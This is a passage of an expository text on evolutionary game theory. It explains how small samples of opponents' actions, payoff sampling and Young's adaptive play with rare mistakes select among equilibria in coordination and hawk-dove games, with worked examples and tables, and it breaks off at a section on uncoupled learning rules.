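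### Actions that one sighting can justify

Oyama and colleagues use a game with a risky and a safe action. Both players have the same payoffs, shown here with the small bonus for matching on the safe action set to 0.5:

| Own action | Opponent: risky | Opponent: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 4 | 0 |
| **Safe** | 3 | 3.5 |

Both matching profiles are strict equilibria, and both players prefer the risky one. If a share s of opponents play safe, the risky action earns 4(1−s) and the safe one earns 3 + 0.5s. Safe is therefore the best response when s exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

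An action is p-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least a share p of opponents play it. The lower p is, the harder this condition is to satisfy. A 1-dominant action is a strict equilibrium, and a 0-dominant action is strictly dominant. In games with two actions, economists call a ½-dominant action risk-dominant. In the example, safe is p-dominant for every p above 2/9, which includes 1/4 but not 1/5. Risky is p-dominant only for p above 7/9.

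Suppose that everyone samples four opponents. One safe player in a sample of four is a share of 25 per cent, which is above the threshold, so an agent chooses risky only if all four opponents play it. The share of revising agents who choose safe is

w(s) = 1 − (1−s)⁴,

which is greater than s whenever s lies strictly between 0 and 1. When 10 per cent of opponents play safe, for example, risky earns 3.6 and safe earns 3.05, yet 34 per cent of revising agents choose safe. The safe action spreads while it pays less, and it goes on spreading until everyone uses it. Everyone then earns 3.5 instead of the 4 available in the other equilibrium.

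Samples of two or three have the same effect, because one safe opponent makes up an even larger share of the sample. In a sample of five, one safe opponent is only 20 per cent of the sample and doesn't change anyone's choice, so both equilibria are stable.

### Sandholm's theorem

Sandholm proves the general result for a finite population whose members all sample k opponents, with k at least 2. If an action is 1/k-dominant and a positive share of the population plays it at the start, the probability that everyone ends up playing it approaches 1 as the population grows. The game can have any number of actions and other strict equilibria.

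The proof compares how likely the number of people using the dominant action is to rise or fall. The number rises by one when a non-user revises and sees at least one user, and it can fall only when a user revises and sees none. Sandholm's formulas imply that a rise is always at least k times as likely as a fall. A random walk with these odds that starts at m reaches zero with probability at most (1/k)ᵐ. The bound therefore depends on the number of initial users. With samples of two, twenty users are enough to bring the risk of failure below one in a million, and with samples of four, ten are enough. Sandholm's exact calculation for samples of two gives the same answer in terms of population size. If at least 5 per cent of the population start with the dominant action, 381 people are enough to keep the risk below one in a million.

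Selection is also fast. In a large population, the safe action's share in the example rises from 1 to 99 per cent in about 5.8 units of time, or roughly six revisions per agent. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it takes about 6.5 units. With samples of two, the dynamic is ds/dt = s(1−s), and the rise from 1 to 99 per cent takes about 9.2 units. These times don't depend on population size, whereas the time needed for selection through rare mistakes can grow exponentially with it.

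### From one population to two

Sandholm's theorem and those of Oyama and colleagues concern a single population, but the main step also works for buyers and sellers. Let m be the smaller of the two populations' shares of safe players. A revising agent on either side sees at least one safe opponent with probability at least 1 − (1−m)⁴, which is greater than m. The smaller share therefore grows, and both populations converge to the safe action unless nobody uses it at the start. The two roles can have different payoffs, as long as each player's action in the selected equilibrium is 1/k-dominant for that player.

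Hawk-dove never meets this condition. In its coordination form, u₂ = 1/u₁, so the two players' thresholds for a given equilibrium add up to 1. If one player needs to see fewer than half of opponents playing their part in the equilibrium, the other needs to see more than half, so no pure equilibrium can be ½-dominant for both. If both populations have the same mix of sample sizes, the two pure equilibria are mirror images, so either both are stable or neither is. Action sampling can favour one of them only if the two populations differ in how much they observe, as in the earlier example where buyers with one observation gained the advantage over sellers with three.

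For the simpler case of symmetric coordination games, Arigapudi and colleagues show that a state is asymptotically stable with two populations exactly when both have the same share p of the first action and p is stable in the one-population version. To see why, suppose the first action is more common among buyers than among sellers. Sellers, who sample buyers, then see it more often than buyers do, so revising sellers choose it more often than revising buyers do. This narrows the gap, and the departure of old agents narrows it further at rate 1. After five units of time, less than 1 per cent of the original gap remains. Once the shares are equal, each follows the one-population equation.

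This argument holds only if agents who see more of an action are more likely to choose it. In hawk-dove they are less likely to choose it, so a gap between buyers and sellers can widen.

### How many poorly informed agents it takes

Oyama and colleagues extend Sandholm's theorem to populations with unequal sample sizes. Let θ(j) be the share of agents with j observations. If an action is 1/k-dominant, it spreads from every positive initial share provided that

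Σ θ(j)[1 − (1 − 1/k)ʲ] > 1/k, summed over j = 1, …, k.

The left-hand side is the share of revising agents who make at most k observations and see the action at least once when exactly 1/k of opponents use it. Oyama and colleagues call a distribution that satisfies this condition k-good.

When the action's share p is at most 1/k, one can ignore the agents with more than k observations, since they can only add to the share choosing the action. The response of the other agents is a concave function of p that starts at zero, so if it lies above p at p = 1/k, it also lies above p at all smaller positive values.

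When p exceeds 1/k, the agents with large samples also choose the action more often than its current share. This follows from a fact about dice that Oyama and colleagues credit to Sergiu Hart. When a fair die with k faces is rolled n times, at least one face must come up in at least 1/k of the rolls. Every face has the same probability of doing so, so that probability is at least 1/k. An agent with n observations therefore chooses the action with probability at least 1/k when its share is 1/k. Her response curve crosses the diagonal only once between 0 and 1, from below, so it stays above the diagonal for shares greater than 1/k.

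The required share of poorly informed agents falls quickly as k rises:

| k | Share needed if all small samples have size k | Share needed if sizes 1 to k are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 36.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 29.7% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 24.2% |

The shares must be slightly above these values, and everyone else can have samples of any larger size. In the game with the risky and safe actions, if 37 per cent of agents have four observations, everyone ends up choosing the safe action, even when the rest know the population's behaviour exactly. The two-population argument also holds here if both populations meet the condition.

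### The game with u = 1.5

The coordination game with u₁ = u₂ = 1.5 shows what can happen when the condition fails. Its first action is the best response when more than 40 per cent of the other population plays it, so it is ½-dominant but not ⅓-dominant. In the earlier example, 55 per cent of each population had two observations and the rest were almost perfectly informed. Now let the share with two observations be a.

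While the first action's share p is below 40 per cent, only agents with two observations choose it, and only if they see it at least once, so

w(p) = a(2p − p²).

Setting this equal to p gives p = 0 or p = 2 − 1/a. If a is between 0.5 and 0.625, the second solution is between 0 and 40 per cent and is a stable mixed state. This range of a is slightly wider than the one Arigapudi and colleagues give. If p rises above 40 per cent, the well-informed agents switch to the first action, and everyone else follows.

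| Agents with two observations | First action's final share, if both sides start below 40% | First action's final share, if both sides start above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 55% | 18% | 100% |
| 60% | 33% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column excludes the starting state in which nobody plays the first action. The condition of Oyama and colleagues guarantees convergence to the first action only when a exceeds 2/3. That threshold is higher than necessary when u = 1.5 because it has to work for every game in which the first action is ½-dominant. For u between 1 and 2, the exact boundary with perfectly informed agents is (1+u)/(1+2u), which approaches 2/3 as u approaches 1.

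The stable state with 18 per cent is worse for the players than either pure equilibrium. They earn 0.72 on average, compared with 1 if everyone plays the second action and 1.5 if everyone plays the first. Having less information would help the players leave this state. If 20 per cent of the population, all previously well informed, relied on a single observation while 55 per cent still had two, the left-hand side of the condition would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.51. This is just above the required 0.5, so everyone ends up playing the first action and earning 1.5. Agents with one observation copy what they see, so they reproduce the first action's current share instead of holding it back.

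Selection thus depends on the whole distribution of sample sizes and not on the average, which is very large in every row of the table.

### Eliminating actions in rounds

With more than two actions, a game may have no 1/k-dominant action even though small samples select a single equilibrium. Oyama and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Peyton Young's work, in which both players have these payoffs:

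| Own action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

No action is ½-dominant. Action 3 is the best response when opponents split evenly between 2 and 3, but action 2 is better when they split evenly between 1 and 3. But if at least half of opponents play 2 or 3, the best response is always 2 or 3. Oyama and colleagues call such a set of actions a ½-best response set. After action 1 is eliminated, action 3 is ½-dominant in the remaining game. An action that survives this repeated elimination is called iterated p-dominant.

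With two observations, an agent chooses action 1 only after seeing it twice. In a single population, its share x₁ therefore follows

dx₁/dt = x₁² − x₁,

and it dies out unless everyone uses it. Agents choose action 3 after seeing it twice or seeing it together with action 2, which gives

dx₃/dt = x₃(x₂ − x₁).

The share of action 3 falls as long as action 1 is more common than action 2. If 90 per cent of the population start with action 1 and 5 per cent with each of actions 2 and 3, the share of action 3 first falls to about 1.7 per cent. It then rises until the whole population plays action 3.

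The initial decline makes the general theorem difficult to prove. The eventual winner might almost vanish during the first round of elimination, so it is not enough to show that each round works separately. Oyama and colleagues rule this out by estimating how fast the eliminated actions decline and using a theorem that combines the stability results of successive rounds. They conclude that the population converges to an iterated 1/k-dominant equilibrium from every state in which somebody plays it, provided that the distribution of sample sizes is k-good. Models with rare mistakes select action 2 in Young's game, so the two approaches can select different equilibria.

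A converse holds for supermodular games, in which actions are ordered and an action's payoff advantage over the one just below it never shrinks when opponents move to higher actions. When the distribution is k-good and has a finite mean, and every agent has at least k observations, an equilibrium attracts almost every starting state if and only if it is iterated 1/k-dominant. The "only if" part needs the minimum of k observations because agents with smaller samples could spread an action that is not 1/k-dominant.

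One supermodular example adds a compromise between two technologies, A and B. Users of A earn 2 with a compatible partner and nothing with a user of B. Technology B pays less but is safer. For a cost c, a player can adopt both:

| Own choice | Opponent: A | Opponent: both | Opponent: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Both** | 2 − c | 2 − c | 1.2 − c |
| **B** | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If every agent samples two opponents, an agent who sees one user of A and one of B would get an average payoff of 1 from A, 1.1 from B and 1.6 − c from adopting both.

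- If c is above 0.5, she chooses B. She also chooses B after seeing one user of B and one of both, so a single sighting of B is always enough, and B takes over.
- If c is below 0.4, she adopts both in each of these cases. Agents then choose B only after seeing it twice, so B dies out. After that, nobody has a reason to pay for both, and everyone ends up with A.
- If c is between 0.4 and 0.5, universal A and universal B are both stable, and the outcome depends on the start.

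A low-cost compromise thus moves the population from an equilibrium with a payoff of 1.2 to one with a payoff of 2, although nobody uses the compromise in the end. With samples of two, the outcomes for high and low costs are the same when the players come from two populations.

### Selection by trying actions

Payoff sampling can also select one of two strict equilibria, but by a different criterion. Sethi considers a coordination game in which both players have these payoffs, where y is below 1 and x is below 0:

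| Own action | Opponent: first | Opponent: second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | x |
| **Second** | y | 0 |

Suppose that agents try each action once and that a share p of opponents play the first. If an agent meets one of them while trying the first action, she earns 1, which the second action cannot match. If she meets an opponent who plays the second action, she earns x. This can still win if x is greater than y and the trial of the second action meets an opponent who plays the first. In that case,

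w(p) = p + p(1−p) = 2p − p²,

and the first action takes over from every positive share. If x is less than y, the first action wins only when its own trial meets a matching opponent. Then w(p) = p, so every state is stationary and nothing is selected.

Agents who sample two opponents' actions and choose the first action if it appears at least once also have the response function 2p − p². The argument about the smaller of two shares therefore extends Sethi's single-population result to buyers and sellers.

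The criterion compares the two actions' payoffs when players fail to match. When x = −1 and y = −2, the second action gives the lower payoff after a failed match, and payoff sampling selects the first action. When x = −1 and y = −0.5, payoff sampling selects neither action. The first action is ½-dominant in both games, so sampling two opponents' actions selects it in both.

### What larger samples guarantee

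Small samples can select a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everyone, or a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. The second possibility disappears as the sample size k grows, at least for stationary states, because any limit of S(k) equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by contradiction.

If the limit were not a Nash equilibrium, some action a would keep a positive share of agents even though another action b earned more on average. But with enough trials, the average payoffs in an agent's samples are almost certainly close to the true ones, so b almost always beats a. The share of agents who choose a would then shrink towards zero, so it could not stay positive in the limit. With two populations, the same reasoning applies to each separately.

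Because shares lie between 0 and 1, every sequence of S(k) equilibria has a convergent subsequence. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, all the S(k) equilibria must therefore approach it. If it has several, some may never be limits. Osborne and Rubinstein give this example of a symmetric game:

| Own action | Opponent: T | Opponent: M | Opponent: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
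| **B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If M and B are equally common, every action earns 1 on average, so every such mixture is a Nash equilibrium. M and B are also equally common at every S(k) equilibrium, but as k grows these equilibria approach only one of the mixtures. An agent who tries T always gets a total of exactly k. Her totals from M and B vary around k, and with many trials each is about equally likely to be above or below it. She chooses T only if both are below k, which happens with a probability of about 1/4 because the trials are independent. The S(k) equilibria therefore approach shares of 1/4 for T and 3/8 each for M and B. Since the average payoffs are equal, T's share is smaller only because its total never exceeds k.

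Testing each action more times can also leave everyone worse off. In another of their examples, the first action earns 0 against itself and 2 against the second, while the second earns 0 against the first and 1 against itself. With one trial of each action, 59 per cent of players choose the first, and the average payoff is 0.66. As the number of trials per action, k, grows, the share choosing the first action approaches 100 per cent and the average payoff approaches zero.

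These results locate the rest points, but populations may not converge to them. In hawk-dove, all three Nash equilibria are limits of S(k) equilibria, so the theorem does not select among them. When g = l = 0.96, the symmetric mixed state loses its stability at 20 trials, although it is then closer to the mixed Nash equilibrium than before. From 20 trials on, only the pure equilibria can attract populations that start near them, and which one the populations reach depends on where they start.

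Every strict equilibrium is stable once samples are large enough, so larger samples bring the stationary states closer to Nash equilibria but also restore the dependence on the initial state that small samples removed.

### When the start cannot matter under any rule

So far, the answer has depended on how agents respond to their samples. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past*, ask what follows from the number of observations alone. In their model, a fixed share of a large population leaves in each period, and the newcomers see the actions of a random number of people, possibly none. Newcomers can respond in any way that does not change over time. Three results depend on the average number of observations:

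- If the average is below 1, the population converges to the same state from every start, whatever rule the newcomers use.
- If it is above 1, some rule has several stationary states. Up to an average of 2, whether any rule can have several stable ones depends on the details of the sampling.
- If it is above 2, there is always some rule with several stable states.

The first result follows from comparing two populations whose behaviour differs by a small share e. A newcomer with j observations sees a different sample with probability at most je. The share of newcomers who choose differently is therefore at most e times the average number of observations. If that average is below 1, each generation of newcomers differs by less than the people it observed, so the difference dies out.

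Heller and Mohlin illustrate how sharp the boundary is with a population in which 99 per cent of newcomers copy one person. If the remaining 1 per cent see nobody and choose at random, the average number of people seen is 0.99, and the population always approaches an even split. If they instead see three people and follow the majority, the average is 1.02, and whichever action starts with a majority takes over. Both changes are slow, however. In continuous time, a small deviation from the even split takes about 69 revisions per agent to halve in the first case and about 139 to double in the second.

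The first result rarely applies to action sampling as defined so far, because every agent has at least one observation, which means the average cannot be below 1. The result requires some agents with no observations, and these agents limit the states to which the population can converge. A pure equilibrium can persist only if they all happen to choose the equilibrium action. The population may therefore be guaranteed to converge to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

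Agents who respond weakly to what they see have a similar effect to agents who see nothing. Heller and Mohlin therefore weight each sample size by the most that a sample of that size can change behaviour. If everyone sees one person and chooses the first action with probability 0.9 after seeing it and 0.2 otherwise, the weighted average sample size is 0.7. The share of the population choosing the first action then converges to two thirds from any starting point.

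With separate populations of buyers and sellers, a difference among sellers affects buyers, whose response then affects sellers, so the same argument requires the product of the two populations' averages to be below 1. One side's average can therefore exceed 1 if the other side observes little enough.

Heller and Mohlin prove that in a single population with two actions and at most two observations, no rule can have more than one stable state, because the response function is at most quadratic. This result also does not extend to two populations. In hawk-dove with g = l = 2/3, when agents in both populations sample two actions, the stable states are the two pure equilibria. The combined response of the two populations is a polynomial of degree four, which can cross the diagonal enough times to allow both.

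## Learning from a record of past play with occasional mistakes

When samples are large, every strict equilibrium is stable under action sampling, so the starting state determines which one the populations reach. Occasional mistakes can remove this dependence. If agents sometimes choose an action at random, a run of mistakes will eventually move the populations from one equilibrium to another, and they will spend most of their time at the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave. Young (1993) builds a theory of equilibrium selection on this idea in *The Evolution of Conventions*, where agents learn from a sample of past rounds.

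### Adaptive play

Young's learning process, adaptive play, works as follows in a game between buyers and sellers:

1. One random buyer and one random seller meet to play the game.
2. Each looks up k of the last m rounds, chosen at random, and notes what the other role did in them.
3. Each plays a best response to this sample. If two actions tie, either may follow.
4. With a small probability ε, an agent ignores the sample and picks an action at random.
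5. The new round enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

*Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (Aurell and Karreskog, 2020) gives the example of someone bidding for a house. She may never have taken part in such an auction, but she knows how some earlier ones went and expects the other bidders to behave similarly. The model therefore suits situations that each person rarely faces.

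The state of the process is the whole record, including the order of the rounds. If the record consists of m repetitions of the same strict equilibrium, every possible sample leads to the same best responses, and play never changes unless someone makes a mistake. Young calls such a record a convention.

### A loop of miscoordination

Agents who use the entire record may never reach a convention. Take the hawk-dove game with g = l = 2/3, in which an agent plays hawk if fewer than two thirds of the observed opponents did. Let the record contain five rounds, let everyone use all five, and suppose that buyers and sellers have acted alike in each of them. Both sides then see the same record and respond in the same way:

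| Round | Past actions of each side, oldest first | Hawks | Both now play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D D H H H | 3 | hawk |
| 2 | D H H H H | 4 | dove |
| 3 | H H H H D | 4 | dove |
| 4 | H H H D D | 3 | hawk |
| 5 | H H D D H | 3 | hawk |
| 6 | H D D H H | 3 | hawk |
| 7 | D D H H H | 3 | hawk, as in round 1 |

The players never coordinate. Over the loop, each side plays hawk two thirds of the time, exactly as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but the players earn 1/3 on average, compared with 5/9 in that equilibrium. The problem therefore shows up in average payoffs but not in average frequencies.

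If buyers now sample only four of the five rounds, a buyer's sample in round 1 leaves out a dove with probability 2/5. She then sees three hawks in four, which is more than two thirds, and plays dove while the seller plays hawk. In the next round, the sellers' record is D H H H H, so any four rounds contain at least three hawks and the next buyer also plays dove. The buyers' record is D H H H D, so the seller plays hawk again. This repeats, and after five rounds the record contains only dovish buyers and hawkish sellers.

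*Memory retrieval and harshness of conflict in the hawk–dove game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2022) proves that play in hawk-dove is certain to reach a convention if at least one side samples less than the whole record. If both sides use the whole record, convergence is certain only if a tie is possible or if some number of hawks would make one side play hawk and the other dove. A tie can break the loop because each agent may then choose either action, so the two sides can come to differ. In this game, a six-round record produces a tie when it contains four hawks, which is exactly two thirds.

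A longer record of play does not guarantee convergence. Fictitious play, which uses every past round, converges in many kinds of games, but Foster and Young show in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that it can fail to converge even when players want to coordinate.

### When play must reach a convention

Young's convergence theorem covers weakly acyclic games, in which players can reach a strict equilibrium from any pair of actions by switching to best responses one at a time. Hawk-dove is weakly acyclic because a single switch leads from two hawks, or from two doves, to a pure equilibrium. Matching pennies is not, because it has no pure equilibrium.

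*Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) summarises the theorem that if agents make no mistakes and sample a small enough part of the record, play in a weakly acyclic game reaches a convention from every initial record. A strict equilibrium alone does not guarantee this, because best responses may cycle without reaching the equilibrium. Young constructs a two-player example with a twelve-step cycle.

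The proof looks for one lucky series of samples that leads to a convention:

1. For k rounds, all agents happen to draw the same k old rounds, so the same pair of actions occurs k times in a row.
2. For the next k rounds, agents in one role happen to draw this recent run and switch to the best response to it. Agents in the other role still draw the old rounds and keep their action.
3. Further blocks of k rounds follow, each with one switch, until play reaches a strict equilibrium.
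4. From then on, everyone draws the run of equilibrium play until it fills the record.

If the longest necessary path has L switches, the first three steps take (L+1)k rounds, and the k old rounds must stay in the record throughout. A record of m rounds is therefore long enough if k is at most m/(L+2). From any record, the lucky series has probability at least q > 0. The chance that play has not reached a convention after r attempts is then at most (1−q)ʳ, which goes to zero as r grows.

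In two-action coordination games L is 1, so this argument allows samples of up to a third of the record. Much of the literature uses a limit of one half. *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games* (Holdahl and van den Nouweland, 2024) shows that in these games, leaving out any part of the record is enough for play to converge. It also shows that how much of the record players sample does not affect which conventions are most likely in the long run.

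### Counting mistakes

Without mistakes, play stays forever in the first convention it reaches, which depends on the initial record and chance. Mistakes keep play moving between conventions, and the share of time it spends in each converges to a value that does not depend on the initial record. A convention is stochastically stable if this share stays above zero as the mistake probability ε approaches zero.

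With two conventions A and B, we can find the stochastically stable one by counting mistakes. Let r(A) be the smallest number of mistakes that can lead from A to B, and r(B) the smallest number that can lead back. When ε is small, play leaves A at a rate roughly proportional to ε raised to the power r(A), and B at a rate roughly proportional to ε raised to the power r(B). If r(A) is larger, play leaves A much less often than B and spends almost all of its time at A, so A is stochastically stable.

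In the earlier game, where matching on the risky action earns 4 and matching on the safe action earns 3.5, an agent plays safe if more than 2/9 of the sampled opponents do.

| Sample size k | Mistakes needed to leave the risky convention | Mistakes needed to leave the safe convention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 |

With k = 5, moving from the risky convention to the safe one requires two sellers to play safe by mistake within a short time. If the next few buyers all happen to sample both mistakes, they play safe too, and sellers who sample these buyers then play safe without further mistakes. The reverse move takes four mistakes, so the safe convention is stochastically stable. When ε falls to a tenth, the time spent in the safe convention relative to the risky one rises about a hundredfold. Under action sampling without mistakes, both equilibria are stable at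 this sample size.

In the standard form of a two-role coordination game, a player gives up the first action when the other player's deviations make up a share of at least uᵢ/(1+uᵢ) of the sample, and gives up the second when they make up at least 1/(1+uᵢ). Suppose that both roles have the same sample size and that u₁ is the larger of the two values. The role with u₂ is then the easier one to dislodge from the first equilibrium, and the role with u₁ from the second. The first equilibrium takes more mistakes to leave if

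u₂/(1+u₂) > 1/(1+u₁), or equivalently u₁u₂ > 1,

apart from rounding to whole mistakes. This is the definition of risk dominance for games with two roles: the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating. The players' losses are u₁ and u₂ at the first equilibrium, and 1 each at the second.

For his result on large samples and records, Young also assumed that agents use at most half of the record. Computations in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) suggested that this restriction might be unnecessary, and Holdahl and van den Nouweland later proved that it is.

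The connection with risk dominance depends on agents never drawing the same round twice in one sample. Bokrantz describes a model by Sjaak Hurkens in which agents can draw a round repeatedly. A sample can then consist entirely of one repeated mistake, so a single mistake can be enough to leave either convention, and both remain possible in the long run.

With three actions, the easiest way to move from one equilibrium to another may be through mistakes that use the third action. In Young's three-action game, action 3 takes over when everyone samples two opponents, but action 2 is selected when mistakes are rare and samples are large. Moving from the equilibrium on action 2 to the one on action 3 requires 2/5 of a sample to play action 3 by mistake. The reverse move requires only 3/8 to play action 1 by mistake, because action 2 then earns 5 and action 3 earns 8 × 5/8 = 5. Since 2/5 and 3/8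 are close, small changes in the payoffs could change which action is selected.

Which equilibrium is selected also depends on how agents make mistakes. In Young's model, a mistake is equally likely however much payoff it loses. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, compares this with logit choice, which weights each mistake in the count by the payoff it loses, and probit choice, which weights it by half the square of that loss. Ten mistakes with small losses can then be more likely than five with large ones. Staudigl concludes from earlier work that stochastic stability will not provide a robust theory of selection, and therefore derives results for whole families of noise.

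### When one side remembers more

In the hawk-dove game, u₂ = 1/u₁, so neither pure equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Both are stochastically stable when the sample sizes are equal, but unequal sample sizes can leave only one of them stochastically stable.

Bilancini and colleagues study this case in the version with a resource of value V and a fight of cost C, where g = l = V/C. They call conflict harsh if V/C is below one half and mild if it is above. Suppose that buyers sample four rounds and sellers three:

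| | Harsh conflict, V/C = 0.3 | Mild conflict, V/C = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **To leave "buyers are hawks"** | | |
| Sellers who mistakenly play hawk | 2 | 3 |
| or buyers who mistakenly play dove | 3 | 1 |
| **To leave "sellers are hawks"** | | |
| Buyers who mistakenly play hawk | 1 | 3 |
| or sellers who mistakenly play dove | 3 | 2 |
| **Stochastically stable convention** | buyers are hawks | sellers are hawks |

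When conflict is harsh, hawks back down after seeing a small share of hawkish opponents. That share amounts to fewer rounds in a smaller sample, so the side with less information backs down more easily and ends up playing dove. When conflict is mild, hawks do not back down easily, but doves switch to hawk after seeing a small share of dovish opponents. The side with the smaller sample again responds first, so it becomes the hawkish side and benefits from having less information.

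If the two sides' samples are the same size but fights cost them different amounts relative to the prize, the side with the lower relative cost plays hawk. If one side's sample is extremely large, only the other side's relative cost matters.

The answer is simpler in Young's model of bargaining, where, as Bilancini and colleagues note, a larger sample always helps. A buyer and a seller each demand a share of a fixed sum, and they receive their demands only if these add up to no more than the sum. Suppose the sum is 30 units and the buyer gets x by convention. If some sellers mistakenly demand one unit more, a buyer who insists on x loses the whole deal with them, whereas demanding x − 1 secures every deal. She concedes when the greedy sellers make up at least 1/x of her sample, or k₁/x sellers if her sample size is k₁. By the same reasoning, a seller with sample size k₂ concedes when he sees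 at least k₂/(30−x) greedy buyers.

Let k₁ = 200 and k₂ = 100. At an even split, buyers concede after about 13 mistakes and sellers after about 7, so play tends to move in the buyers' favour. At x = 20, both sides concede after 10 mistakes, and this division is the hardest to upset, apart from rounding. In general, the buyers' share of the sum at the hardest division to upset is k₁/(k₁+k₂). With equal samples and payoffs equal to the amounts received, each side gets half, as in the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains.

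Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, consider cleverer agents, who predict the opponent's best response and respond to that. They find that this is sometimes an advantage, but the Nash solution remains the long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

Counting mistakes can give a different answer from action sampling with the same sample sizes. Suppose g = l = 1/4, buyers have one observation and sellers have three. Under action sampling, buyers become the hawks from almost every start. But one mistake can upset either convention, so both are stochastically stable. After one seller mistakenly plays hawk, play can leave the convention with hawkish buyers only if at least three buyers happen to sample that round before it drops out of the record, and so play dove. A seller must then happen to sample three of these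 dove plays. With a record of 20 rounds, the first event has a probability of about 8 per cent. If exactly three buyers have played dove, the second has a probability of 1 in 1,140 in each round. These probabilities do not affect the count because they do not shrink with ε. In an infinite population such coincidences never happen, and the mistake dies out.

### Why pure conventions and stable mixing can both be right

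Adaptive play always leads to pure equilibria in hawk-dove if agents sample less than the whole record and mistakes are rare. Arigapudi and colleagues found that the same sampling behaviour can hold the populations in a stable mixed state under different assumptions about population size and time.

Aurell and Karreskog's model makes the connection exact. They replace the fixed record with one that fades, so that the chance of sampling a round falls by a factor β, slightly below 1, with each round that follows. Let p₂ be the probability that a sampled seller was a hawk. If the next seller plays hawk, p₂ becomes βp₂ + 1 − β, and otherwise it becomes βp₂. Since the next seller plays hawk with probability w₂, the average change is

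(1−β)(w₂ − p₂).

This is the equation for action sampling in infinite populations, multiplied by 1−β, which sets the speed. When β is close to 1, each round changes the record very little, so chance deviations largely cancel out and play follows the equation closely for a long time.

Over unlimited time, however, unlikely runs occur. Aurell and Karreskog prove that when β is fixed and mistakes become rare, play concentrates on minimal CURB blocks, the smallest sets of actions that contain every best response to play within the set. In hawk-dove, these blocks are the two pure equilibria.

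In the game with g = l = 1/4, if three quarters of agents have one observation and the rest have three, the stable mixed state has 45 per cent hawks on each side. If agents instead sample a record of only ten rounds, in which each side played hawk about 45 per cent of the time, the chance that the next ten rounds all match a hawkish buyer with a dovish seller is about 1 in 1,100. The reverse pattern is equally likely. Either run creates a convention that only mistakes can end. Play can also drift towards a convention less directly, so with such a short record it will not stay mixed for long. Once the record is long enough, the expected wait for a convention grows exponentially with the record's length.

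| Setting | Outcome in this game |
|---|---|
| Infinite populations, no mistakes | 45% hawks on each side |
| Finite record, no mistakes | one of the pure equilibria, permanently |
| Finite record, rare mistakes | long periods at each pure equilibrium, with equal time in both |

The record of past play can also grow forever. Kaniovski and Young (1995), in *Learning dynamics in games with stochastic perturbations*, study fictitious play in which agents have incomplete information about past actions, varying payoffs and occasional trembles. In two-action games, play converges with certainty to a point close to a stable Nash equilibrium, whether pure or mixed. Each new round changes the frequencies in a long record by less than the one before, so chance eventually can no longer move play from one stable state to another. The influence of early history therefore lasts, whereas mistakes erase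 it when the record is finite.

The limit is close to a Nash equilibrium only if the disturbances are small, which here means that the samples must be large. The result also requires agents to respond to the other population, since Kaniovski and colleagues later showed that a few imitators can cause play to cycle.

### How long selection takes

The usual objection to stochastic stability is that selection takes too long to matter. If agents in the game with the risky and safe actions choose at random 1 per cent of the time, they pick the wrong action in one round out of 200. With samples of five from a record of ten rounds, leaving the risky convention takes two mistakes, which fall within the same record about once in 2,200 rounds. With samples of 20 from a record of 40, it takes five mistakes, which fall within the same record only about once in two million rounds. Departures are rarer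 still, because agents must also happen to sample all the mistakes.

The wait can be much longer if agents respond to the current behaviour of the whole population. With 100 agents on each side and exact information, at least 23 agents on one side must play safe by mistake at about the same time, and this number grows in proportion to the population. Arieli and Young show in *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Evolution in Population Games* that when independent shocks to individuals drive the changes, the time needed to get close to Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size. In adaptive play, the number of mistakes needed depends on the sample size and not on the population size.

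Selection can nevertheless be fast if mistakes are not extremely rare. Return to action sampling in large populations with k = 5, where an agent plays safe after seeing at least two safe opponents. If a share ε of revising agents choose at random, the response function is

w(s) = (1−ε)[1 − (1−s)⁵ − 5s(1−s)⁴] + ε/2,

where s is the share of opponents who play safe. For ε = 5 per cent, this equals s at just under 4 per cent, and populations that start with everyone playing risky stop there. Above about 6 per cent, this stationary state no longer exists, and w(s) exceeds s until almost everyone plays safe. For ε = 10 per cent, the safe action's share rises from zero to 90 per cent in about eleven revisions per agent, however large the populations are.

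Small samples reduce the share of mistakes needed for the safe action to take over from zero. With exact information, random choices alone would have to bring its share above 2/9, which requires ε to exceed 44 per cent. With samples of five, a small share of random choices is enough, because some agents see two safe choices in their sample and switch. With samples of two to four, a single initial user of the safe action can set off the same process without further mistakes, by Sandholm's theorem.

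Long waits therefore result from taking ε to zero when both equilibria are stable. The objection is strongest when agents have large samples and rarely make mistakes. When they have small samples and make mistakes fairly often, selection can be quick, but the populations then settle only near the selected equilibrium. In the example with ε = 10 per cent, about 5 per cent of agents still play risky.

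### What no learning rule of this kind can guarantee

Some limits apply to broad classes of learning rules even with unlimited time. Economists call a rule uncoupled if a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Both sampling rules are uncoupled, because an agent who samples actions needs to know only her own payoffs and what opponents did, and an agent who samples payoffs needs only her own results.

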